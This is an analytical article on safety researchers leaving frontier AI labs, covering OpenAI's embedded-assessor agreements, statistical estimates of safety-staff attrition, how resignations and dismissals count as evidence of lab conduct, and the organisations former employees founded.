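Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and may read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work. It approves each staff member, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the report. Transluce will tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

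Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms, which Zvi quotes, OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined.

These are real gains over the summer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's main criticisms of the new agreements rest on what OpenAI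 and the assessors published.

### Objections from the dismissed researchers

Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni said that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Balesni wrote that in the week he left, within three weeks of the promise, outside auditors were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

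The three have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but others support them on this point. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in the same story that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Anthropic had given METR employee-like access in October while keeping its model architectures secret, so a lab can offer more access than OpenAI did and still protect its most valuable designs.

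OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. But if one of those employees approaches Apollo first, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, few employees with a serious worry are likely to accept that condition. They can still go to the board or a regulator, but an embedded assessor would have been easier to approach.

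The assessments also have gaps in the subjects they cover. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommended continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and coverage of three areas: alignment, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and the security controls and permissions that limit what those agents can do. OpenAI's agreements cover alignment fairly well and monitoring partly. None of the four assessors focuses mainly on the agents' permissions and the security controls, which failed in July.

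Zvi objects that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the programme supports its pledges under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

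## Measuring how many safety staff leave

No frontier lab publishes how many safety staff it has or how many leave each year. Outsiders estimate these numbers from news reports, LinkedIn profiles and the memories of former employees, and their totals vary widely. The best-known figure is one man's estimate that OpenAI lost nearly half of its long-term safety researchers in 2024.

### What a sound count needs

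A sound count starts with a list of everyone on the safety staff on a particular day, made before anyone knows who will leave. Without one, it is easy to remember the people who resigned publicly and forget the colleagues who stayed. The count also needs a fixed period, since losing half a team in six months is different from losing half in five years. It should include hires, because a team of 30 that loses 14 people and hires 20 has grown, even if it has lost much of its experience.

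Finally, the count needs a base rate, meaning how often people leave a comparable group. The best comparison would be with non-safety researchers of similar seniority at the same lab over the same months, because they get the same offers from rivals and live through the same upheavals.

Outsiders have no complete list of the labs' safety staff. The best attempt came from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, after the labs declined to give a Bloomberg columnist any figures. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of the column, gives 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai counted generously, including fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic objected to Glass.ai's figure of 119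 for its safety staff partly because it spreads safety work across its key teams.

The measured departure rate can depend on which list of staff is used. In an online comment on who had left OpenAI since Anthropic's founding, Lempel checked the seven members of OpenAI's main alignment team named on a research paper and found four still there. The team looks less stable given that it had lost its leader, and that the head of interpretability and two executives who had overseen or guided its work had left for Anthropic. Lempel also acknowledged not recording new hires in the same way.

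Even a good list misses people who arrive and leave between two counts. Jacob Coxon, who spent four months at Anthropic, would not have been on a list made in January 2026. Reorganisations can also make people who stayed look like departures. A count of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team would have fallen to zero in February 2026, although all seven members only changed teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

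### Kokotajlo's estimate

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He described a slow and steady exodus during 2024. He had quit in April, so for the months after that he presumably relied on friends who still worked there. His estimate did not include staff working on the safety of OpenAI's current models. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record but did not give a number.

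The count of 14 exits is probably about right. Fortune named ten of the people who left, and adding Kokotajlo himself, William Saunders, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov makes 14. The match may be partly luck, since Gretchen Krueger would make it 15 and it is debatable whether a few of the others belong. The number who stayed is much less certain because nobody has published their names.

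The 16 may also have included new hires. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI grew by nearly 1,000 employees, to 1,700, in the year to October 2024, and some of the newcomers may have worked on AGI safety. If Kokotajlo counted them, more than 14 of the original group had left.

Others repeated the estimate with more certainty. Two months later, Fortune wrote that it "had become clear" that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had departed, a wider group than Kokotajlo had described. Obsolete credited Fortune with reporting that more than half of the AGI safety staff had left, although 14 out of 30 is 47%.

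### Public trackers

Several websites list people who have left, but a list of names gives only the number of exits. Longterm Wiki's *Lab Behavior & Industry* reports more than 25 senior safety departures from OpenAI in 2024, but the names it lists include the chief technology officer and the chief communications officer, and it dates Tom Cunningham's exit a year too early. It also notes that nobody has published the size of the safety teams over time. *The People Who Built These Systems Are Leaving Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in an unsigned database, calls the concentration of departures "unprecedented" but says that no academic analysis of the pattern exists yet. Nobody has the earlier counts needed to show whether it is unprecedented.

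Three lists from one service, which compiles answers from public web pages, show how much the rules of counting matter. All three cover researchers who moved between frontier labs from January 2025:

| List | Labs covered | Ends | Moves found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* | 8 | 24 August 2026 | 21 |
| Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* | 6 | 28 August 2026 | 27 |
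| Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gives way to a 2026 exodus* | 8 | 3 September 2026 | 41 |

The total nearly doubled in ten days, which must be mostly due to differences in definitions and searching. None of the lists is designed to include Josh Engels, who joined a nonprofit, or Alex Turner, who left without a new job.

### Retention and turnover

The most widely quoted figures on how long lab employees stay come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses public LinkedIn profiles. SignalFire (2025) calculated the share of new employees who were still at each company after two years. The Anthropic figure covers people hired from 2021 to early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The figure for OpenAI is 67%. If people leave at the same rate in both years, about 82% (√0.67) stay each year and about 18% leave.

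| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

These figures cover all staff, including sales and recruitment, and Meta's covers the whole company. People also update LinkedIn late or not at all. Fortune (2025) said the 80% applied to employees "hired over the last two years". That would include people who had started the month before, which would make the figure almost meaningless.

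SignalFire's next data, in August 2025, was much more favorable to Meta. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that two engineers had joined Meta for each one who left, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too young for their retention to be judged reliably. That caution applies equally to the May figures.

SignalFire (2026) did not update the retention rates for individual labs, and The Pragmatic Engineer was still quoting the 2025 rates in 2026. The new report gives an attrition rate of about 9% for engineers at twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, and about 13% for sales and design staff. These rates are probably annual, but the report does not state the period. The 9% is less than half the 20% implied for Meta's new hires, perhaps because people who have stayed for years are less likely to leave.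 No official turnover figures for AI labs appear to exist.

Newer data comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki excludes managers, so its data probably omits people like Jan Leike or Johannes Heidecke.

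A ratio of hires to exits is not an attrition rate, because it can fall when more people leave or when the company hires fewer. But the ratio and the growth in headcount can be used together to estimate the rate. Zeki reports that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year. If OpenAI hires 5.7 people for each one who leaves, it gains a net 4.7 people per exit, so exits must equal about 97 ÷ 4.7, or 21%, of the headcount at the start of the year. This is only a rough check, because the growth rate is an average since 2022 and the ratio is for 2025, but the estimate is close to the 18% from LinkedIn.

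Zeki also counted departures from a fixed list. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has 29 named authors, and 13 have left the company. Over five years, that is about 11% a year, almost exactly the ordinary rate that SignalFire's figures imply for DeepMind, though Nolan calls these heavy losses and the five-year total of 45% sounds nearly as bad as Kokotajlo's 47%.

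### A worked example

Suppose that OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff were no more likely to leave than its other employees, so that each had an 18% chance of going within a year. On average, five or six would leave. The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly *k* of them do:

C(30, *k*) × 0.1815<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.8185<sup>30−*k*</sup>

Here C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 30. Adding up the results for every *k* from 14 to 30 gives the chance of 14 or more exits, about 3 in 10,000. Allowing a full year favors OpenAI, because Kokotajlo was describing roughly the first eight months of 2024. Dismissals count as exits, as they do in SignalFire's retention figures.

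This result depends heavily on the assumptions, although at face value it almost rules out ordinary turnover. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of 14 or more exits |
|---|---|
| 30 people, one year, 18% attrition, everyone decides separately | 0.03% |
| The exits took eight months | 0.0005% |
| The exits took two years | 8% |
| The group had 40 members, and Kokotajlo forgot ten who stayed | 0.8% |
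| Ordinary attrition for such researchers was 30% a year | 4% |
| People left in groups of three | 2% |

The period and the membership both come from Kokotajlo's memory. He said the exits happened in 2024, so they probably didn't span two years, but in recalling a group of "about 30" he might easily have included people who left in 2023. He could also have overlooked quiet colleagues who stayed. The 30% attrition rate is a guess at what might be normal for a small group of researchers whom rivals wanted to hire.

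The formula itself assumes that one person's exit has no effect on anyone else's, which is a problem because departures can cluster. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that researchers who leave to start companies are "bringing some of their friends with them". In June 2026 Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced their exits from DeepMind two days apart, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), and two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him to Anthropic.

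Colleagues who react separately to the same event, such as the fight over Sam Altman or the loss of both Superalignment leaders in one week, still tend to leave at about the same time. The formula therefore doesn't fit the OpenAI exits even if, as Kokotajlo said, they were not coordinated and people were "individually giving up". The last row of the table shows the result for ten groups of three whose members always leave together. This is a crude simplification, but it makes 14 or more exits about 70 times as likely.

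People also chose to calculate the odds for OpenAI's safety staff because so many of them had left, and they don't do so for the many teams that lost the usual number. If the frontier labs had 50 teams of this size, there would be 150 chances over three years for a loss this large. The probability of seeing at least one would be about 5% if people left independently and about 96% if they left in groups of three.

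That correction is probably too harsh, because the Superalignment announcement had drawn attention to these researchers before the exits began.

The author list of the Superalignment team's December 2023 paper provides a check that does not depend on Kokotajlo's memory. Seven of the twelve people on it had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024. At 18% annual attrition, the chance of losing seven or more of twelve people within a full year is about 0.2%. The paper's publication fixed both the list and the starting date before most of the departures. But co-authors are especially likely to leave together, and if these twelve stayed or left in groups of three, the chance would be about 2%.

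It therefore seems likely that OpenAI lost long-term safety researchers faster than other staff in 2024, whatever the reasons, though the evidence against ordinary turnover is much weaker than the figure of 3 in 10,000 suggests. Even this rough calculation isn't possible for 2026. Nobody appears to have published an estimate like Kokotajlo's for the safety staff of Anthropic or DeepMind, and Glass.ai's total of 373 gives a starting size but not the number who have since left.

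## What a departure is evidence of

A resignation alone shows outsiders only that someone wanted to leave. Whether it is also evidence about the company's conduct depends on how likely the same person would have been to leave, and say the same things, if the company had been behaving well.

### Three explanations

A departure may be evidence that the company is acting worse than it claims, perhaps by skipping tests it promised to run. Or the company may be about as careful as its rivals, and the researcher may object to the whole race to build ever more capable AI. The researcher may also just want different work, more money or a rest.

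| Explanation | What the leaver probably says | What colleagues probably do | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Names broken promises, refused requests or skipped tests | Some confirm the details, often anonymously | A gap between what the company promised and what it did |
| Objection to the race | Criticises the whole industry and often praises colleagues | Many agree about the danger and stay | Conduct much like that of rival labs |
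| Ordinary career move | Thanks everyone and mentions a new project | Wish the person well | Nothing unusual |

A departure can have more than one explanation. Sharma and Monalisa point out that each company can think itself responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible, so a researcher might object to the race and also see neglect that the race has caused.

An ordinary career move can be hard to recognise. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2024. By April 2025 he had quietly left the role, and he announced on LinkedIn that he was an "intern" on a healthcare team because he wanted to get back to writing code. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* listed this under "the crumbling of safety leadership". Candela's account fits a career move well, and he stayed at OpenAI. But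 a manager whom the company had pushed aside might have written the same cheerful post, and OpenAI had also moved his predecessor without a public announcement.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab neglects safety. A researcher then resigns and accuses the lab of neglecting safety. The reader guesses that this researcher had a 6% chance of resigning in this way if the lab was neglectful and a 2% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 6 ÷ 2, or 3.

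A probability of 30% is odds of 30 to 70. Multiplying those odds by the ratio of 3 gives 90 to 70, or 56% (90 out of 160). A second resignation, if fully independent and of the same weight, would raise the odds to 270 to 70, or 79%.

Independence here means that, given what the lab is like, one resignation does not make the other more likely. Suppose instead that the second researcher was moved to quit by the first one's letter and added no new information. That could happen almost as easily at a careful lab, so the ratio might be 1.1, and the probability would rise only from 56% to 59%.

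Two sensible readers can accept the same ratio and still reach very different conclusions. A reader who starts at 5% reaches only 14% after the first resignation, while one who starts at 60% reaches 82%. This probably explains much of the disagreement about OpenAI. Girish Sastry, a former employee whom Zvi quotes, wrote after the October 2026 dismissals that OpenAI "has been here many times". A company's record is a good reason to start from a higher figure. But several of the earlier cases are themselves disputed, and a reader who treats each one as proven because of the others is reasoning circularly.

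### What makes a resignation weigh more

A specific, checkable claim is stronger evidence of a real grievance because someone without one would take a risk by making it. Mrinank Sharma's unspecified "pressures" at Anthropic could have come from a serious dispute over safety or from the ordinary strains of a fast-growing company, so his letter is weak evidence of either. Once someone has checked a claim, though, the resignation adds much less evidence. Anyone can read Anthropic's scaling policy, for example, so a reader who gives full weight to both its dropped pledge to pause and Shaya Zarkesh's letter about it is counting some of the evidence twice.

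What a leaver sacrifices or risks is good evidence of their sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million to stay free to criticise OpenAI, which few people would do merely to change jobs. PC Gamer joked that Sharma's shares might just have vested, and the timing of a payout is worth checking, because people in any industry tend to leave after one. Sacrifice is much less useful for telling whether someone left over neglect or over an objection to the race, since people make sacrifices over both. It also doesn't show that a sincere person is right.

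Current staff who support a departed colleague's claim provide the strongest evidence when their employer would prefer to deny it. A researcher at Anthropic can call AI dangerous without contradicting the company, because its chief executive says so too. Confirming that Anthropic had skipped a test would be riskier for the researcher, so it would be stronger evidence of neglect.

How much a departing researcher is in a position to know depends on the claim. Someone who trains models can describe how fast they are improving, but may know little about how a catastrophe would happen. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, argues in a post discussed in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. His objection seems right about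 forecasts of engineered pandemics, for instance, which depend on biology as much as on AI, but it doesn't apply to claims about whether a company gave its safety team the compute it had promised.

A departing researcher's criticism is weaker evidence when their new employer benefits from it. Landymore observes that safety resignations are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the leaver or for a start-up that promises to be safer than ever. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI and then joined Anthropic, which benefits when people think OpenAI is careless. But a researcher who sincerely believed this would also be likely to join Anthropic, so the move is only a modest reason to doubt his criticism. It would be a stronger reason if he had started criticising OpenAI after the job offer.

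Imitation is the hardest of these to judge. PC Gamer quotes an X user, Michal Podlewski, who jokingly called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre" and named Leike, Kokotajlo, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Paul Christiano as its authors. Sutskever and Schulman both praised OpenAI when they left, so fewer departures fit the description than he suggests. Still, later leavers have clearly seen how much attention a dramatic letter can get. An imitator may choose the timing and style of a resignation to get that attention and still report something new, so it makes sense to discount the timing more than the contents.

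A resignation can also be a reaction to a public event. According to Hindustan Times, Jacob Coxon said that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" for him, and he resigned days later. Because his resignation was partly a reaction to a public report, it is weaker evidence of danger for readers who have already taken that report into account. Zarkesh writes that his views shifted a good deal after he left, during hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. His letter is therefore partly testimony about Anthropic and partly a summary of what those people think.

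### Silence

The example of the two resignations left out everyone who stayed. Outsiders hear about whoever quits, and at a large company somebody nearly always does. They rarely choose a researcher in advance and watch whether that person leaves.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 employees. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning publicly over safety in a given year if the lab is careful, and a 3 in 1,000 chance if it is neglectful. The probability of at least one such resignation that year is 63% at the careful lab and 95% at the neglectful one. News that somebody has resigned therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, even though each employee is three times as likely to resign if the lab is neglectful.

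The chance of exactly one resignation is 37% at the careful lab and 15% at the neglectful one. A reader who knew that there had been just one, and that everyone else could speak freely, should lower the probability of neglect from 30% to about 15%, because under these assumptions a neglectful lab would usually have had more than one.

Other employees' silence is evidence about a lab only if they are free to speak. Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees who criticized the company could lose all their vested equity under its exit terms, so they were likely to stay silent whether or not it was neglecting safety. Current employees have even more to lose. Zvi noted that nobody at OpenAI had commented publicly on the October dismissals, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they agreed with the company, feared for their jobs or were following legal advice.

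Fear can also make outside assessments less reliable. The Hans India quotes Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, as worrying that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If she is right, an assessor could interview a dozen people at OpenAI and honestly report few complaints because people were afraid to make them. The report would be more convincing if the assessor also explained how it had protected the people it interviewed.

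The July 2026 petition for pacing is a better guide than resignations to how worried current staff are, because signing it was much easier than resigning. In a post that Zvi quotes, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed, and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees. Most of them presumably still work at the labs, so the handful of public resignations greatly understates how many insiders are worried. But the signatories asked the US government to support pacing across the industry, so the petition is evidence of concern about the race and doesn't show which labs are neglectful.

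### Low attrition

A low attrition rate, such as the one SignalFire's figures imply for Anthropic, is reassuring only if unhappy people would have left. They may stay because their shares are valuable or because they believe in the lab's work. Zarkesh writes that people who define themselves by their altruism find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful. A lab full of such people could keep nearly all of them even if it behaved badly.

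Attrition can also fall because the worried employees have already left. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety team has 20 members who are worried about the company and 20 who are not. Each year 40% of the worried members and 10% of the others leave, and the company replaces them all with people who are not worried.

| Year | Worried at the start | Calm at the start | Attrition that year |
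|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 12 | 28 | 19% |
| 3 | 7 | 33 | 15% |
| 4 | 4 | 36 | 13% |

Attrition would roughly halve in three years, even though the company had not changed its conduct. Its managers could sincerely say morale had never been better. The new recruits might be excellent researchers, but the team would have lost most of the people inclined to object, so outsiders would hear fewer warnings.

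A lab that recruits people because they worry about AI will probably have more safety resignations than its rivals, even if it behaves better than they do. The National called Coxon's resignation from Anthropic "all the more striking" because the company has made responsible development part of its identity. The resignation was surprising, and readers who trusted Anthropic may have had more to reconsider. But because Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, a safety resignation there may be weaker evidence of neglect than the same resignation from a lab that does not.

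### The sceptics' case

Some critics think alarm from insiders deserves very little weight. One argument is that the people who leave share a worldview. Talking Points Memo describes a "very, very strange niche community" whose members assign probabilities to human extinction with no real basis. If people with these beliefs are drawn to the labs and reinforce one another's views there, ten warnings may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

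This is a strong objection to treating leavers' forecasts as independent, but a shared belief isn't necessarily false. Geologists share a worldview about earthquakes, though they can check it against a long record of past earthquakes, and no such record exists for human extinction. Talking Points Memo does not dismiss the warnings altogether. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon but found his account of thinking inside the labs plausible. That distinction seems sensible, since Coxon had seen the thinking inside the labs but was only predicting what AI would do.

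Others say that the warnings are good for business. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are saying that their work is of the highest importance and needs unprecedented investment. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, sees a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic.

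Coxon anticipated this objection in a thread quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. If executives sound calmer in the press than in private, as he claimed, they are hiding some of their alarm, which would make little sense if the alarm were marketing. His stake in OpenAI could gain from the hype, but he has since pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. A pledge is weaker evidence than a completed gift, but it answers the suspicion more directly than his assurances did.

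The most careful version of the marketing argument applies whatever the speaker's motives. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real but argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", because a technology that could end civilisation also sounds capable of routine office work. He notes that hundreds of billions of dollars have gone into AI since an open letter called for a pause in March 2023.

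Replies about sincerity don't answer this argument, but its claim about effects is questionable. AI models also improved enormously after March 2023, which seems reason enough for investors to buy. The warnings also have drawbacks for the industry. The National reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law to ban superintelligent models, and a poll cited by CBS News found that almost two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too quickly.

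Serazio may still be right that alarm makes AI look more powerful than it is. That would be a reason to discount even sincere forecasts, but not to doubt Alex Turner's claim that Google dropped its ban on weapons work, because that claim doesn't help sell chatbots.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is easy to distinguish from an ordinary career move, because he left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested and said he was quitting the industry.

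It is harder to tell whether his departure points to neglect at Anthropic or to an objection to the AI race, because the evidence fits both a neglectful company and a careful one in a dangerous race. He was well placed to judge how models are trained, but less so to judge Anthropic itself, having worked there only four months. He reported no compromise on safety, and his colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed the fear among staff but did not report neglect.

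The resignation therefore deserves a likelihood ratio of perhaps between 1 and 1.5 as evidence that Anthropic acts worse than it claims. This range is a judgement, and at most it would raise a 30% suspicion of neglect to 39%. Mainly because of Hubinger and Marks, the resignation deserves a much higher ratio as evidence that people inside Anthropic think the race itself is reckless.

Anthropic responded that it was building "models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to TechCentral.ie. That answers a charge of neglecting safety, but Coxon mainly objected to the AI race.

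TechCentral.ie also reports that Anthropic had refused to let the UK's AI Security Institute test its newest model, Mythos 5.1, before release. Dario Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting of such models. The refusal bears more directly on whether Anthropic lives up to its claims than anything Coxon wrote. Still, refusing a voluntary test does not strictly contradict wanting a rule that binds everyone, and Anthropic may have had reasons that the article does not give.

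### The October 2026 dismissals

A dismissal needs different explanations from a resignation, because the company ended the job. OpenAI may have dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang in retaliation for their safety work, for a breach it would have punished in anyone, or because of a badly run investigation. The cost criterion does not help here, because the three did not choose to lose their jobs. Dismissed employees also have a reason to prefer an honourable explanation.

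Some of the evidence favours the researchers. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that board members and top executives knew of their dealings with outsiders. They would be foolish to invent this, since those board members and executives could contradict it. One commenter whom Zvi quotes also recalled that the three had defended OpenAI against criticism they thought unfair. If they did, they are less likely to have been looking for a fight.

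Other evidence favours the company. In the statement that Financial Express printed, OpenAI said many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. If that is true, talking to outsiders does not usually get people dismissed there, so something more specific probably happened. OpenAI could make this argument much stronger by showing that those researchers worked under the same rules.

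Both sides have also added to their accounts. In his first post, quoted by The Indian Express, Korbak mentioned only how he had communicated with METR. Two weeks later he told the Journal about "unsanctioned channels" and disappearing messages. The two versions can be consistent, since "the way I communicated" may have meant Signal, but the first left out the part that looked worst for him. OpenAI has widened its accusations without giving details.

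METR could clarify what Korbak told its staff, but it declined to comment to NPR, according to KJZZ. Its silence means little, because it had reasons to stay out of the dispute whichever side was right. METR wanted further access to OpenAI, and by the time of the Journal's report it had hired Ryan Greenblatt, whom Balesni says OpenAI suspected of leaking.

The public evidence as a whole seems to favour retaliation slightly. It is perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as likely under retaliation as under the two innocent explanations combined. A reader who began by thinking retaliation 30% likely would end between 39% and 46%, which is well short of a finding against OpenAI. Retaliation would be a different failing from neglect. A company could punish people for talking to auditors and still test its models thoroughly, although outsiders would then have less reason to believe that it did.

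## What former employees do next

Most researchers who leave a frontier lab keep working in AI. Some join a rival, as Jan Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Others start a company or a nonprofit, work for a government, or invest. A few also become public critics, testifying to lawmakers and writing about what they saw.

### Where they go

Former employees often hold several of these jobs in turn. John Schulman spent about six months at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines Lab as its chief scientist. Paul Christiano led alignment research on language models at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and he has recently joined OpenAI's board. METR, the outside body that investigated the Hugging Face attack, grew out of his nonprofit under Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI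 researcher.

The table lists six organisations that former OpenAI employees founded. The funding figures for Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab come from The Economist, as relayed by Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Anthropic's valuation comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mira Murati did not give safety as her reason for leaving OpenAI, so her exit is not a safety departure, but she recruited some people who had worked on safety there.

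| Organisation | Founders | Purpose | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | Dario and Daniela Amodei and colleagues | Build frontier models and show that a careful company can succeed | Listed in November 2026, worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Build one product, a safe superintelligence | About $8 billion raised; no product in July 2026 |
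| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | Mira Murati and colleagues | Build AI that extends human will and judgement | $2 billion raised at a $12 billion valuation; offers Tinker, a tool for customising models |
| AI Futures Project (2024) | Daniel Kokotajlo | Forecast how advanced AI will develop | Small nonprofit, with Kokotajlo as executive director |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (2026) | Miles Brundage | Make independent audits of frontier labs normal | Nonprofit; had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January |
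| Situational Awareness (2024) | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Invest on the forecast that AI will advance quickly | Hedge fund; disclosed over $5 billion of US holdings, including options, at the end of 2025 |

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest of these to judge. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), published in August by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, noted that the company had released no research in two years and that its website had long held little besides a short mission statement and a recruitment link. Investors were then hinting that its first model was about to appear, but Singh's article of 22 October mentions no model. The company may be doing excellent safety work, but other labs cannot use it and outsiders cannot check it while it remains unpublished.

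Brundage's institute wants to develop standards for auditing labs and persuade companies, insurers and governments to ask for audits, but it does not intend to do the audits itself. At its launch, he and his co-authors proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's short outside tests with limited access, and the highest is continuous scrutiny strong enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty. OpenAI's November agreements with its embedded assessors seem to fall near the bottom of that scale.

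In June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, Aschenbrenner published a long essay arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027. His fund, which is named after the essay, has bought shares in companies that supply chips, electricity and data centres for AI. He therefore profits if the AI race continues, but he probably does little to speed it up, because a fund that buys listed shares mostly pays other investors rather than the companies.

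### Whether leaving slowed the race

Anthropic's founders worried that OpenAI was putting commercial products first when they left, and they now run one of its strongest competitors. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, and Amodei and six co-founders own stakes worth nearly $150 billion.

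Amodei thinks Anthropic's success can make the whole industry safer. NDTV's *Anthropic's Shares Soar 34% On Market Debut, Valuation Hits $2 Trillion* quotes him as saying on the day of the listing that if the company shows it can make the right choices and still prosper, "others in our industry will be inspired to do the same". Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first scaling policy. In September 2026, Sam Altman and Amodei promised on the same day to admit embedded assessors.

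The evidence against him starts with ChatGPT. In November 2023 The Atlantic reported that OpenAI's leaders had told staff a year earlier to launch a chatbot within weeks, after rumours spread inside the company that Anthropic was building one. Anthropic did have a working model but had chosen not to release it. If the report is right, people who left OpenAI partly because it released products too quickly caused it to release ChatGPT sooner, and ChatGPT set off the commercial race.

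The founding of Anthropic probably sped up the AI race. Google already had the money and researchers to compete with OpenAI, so some race was likely anyway, but a third strong lab makes it harder for the other two to pause. Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its own commitment to pause. No one can know whether its founders would have restrained OpenAI or made its models stronger if they had stayed.

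The other new labs matter less so far. According to The Economist, cited by Singh, 29 labs founded over two years raised $23 billion together, and fewer than 35% of them offered a commercial product. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering alone, more than three times as much, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Safe Superintelligence puts little pressure on anyone while it sells nothing. That could change, as *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company expected to have ten times as much compute within a year.

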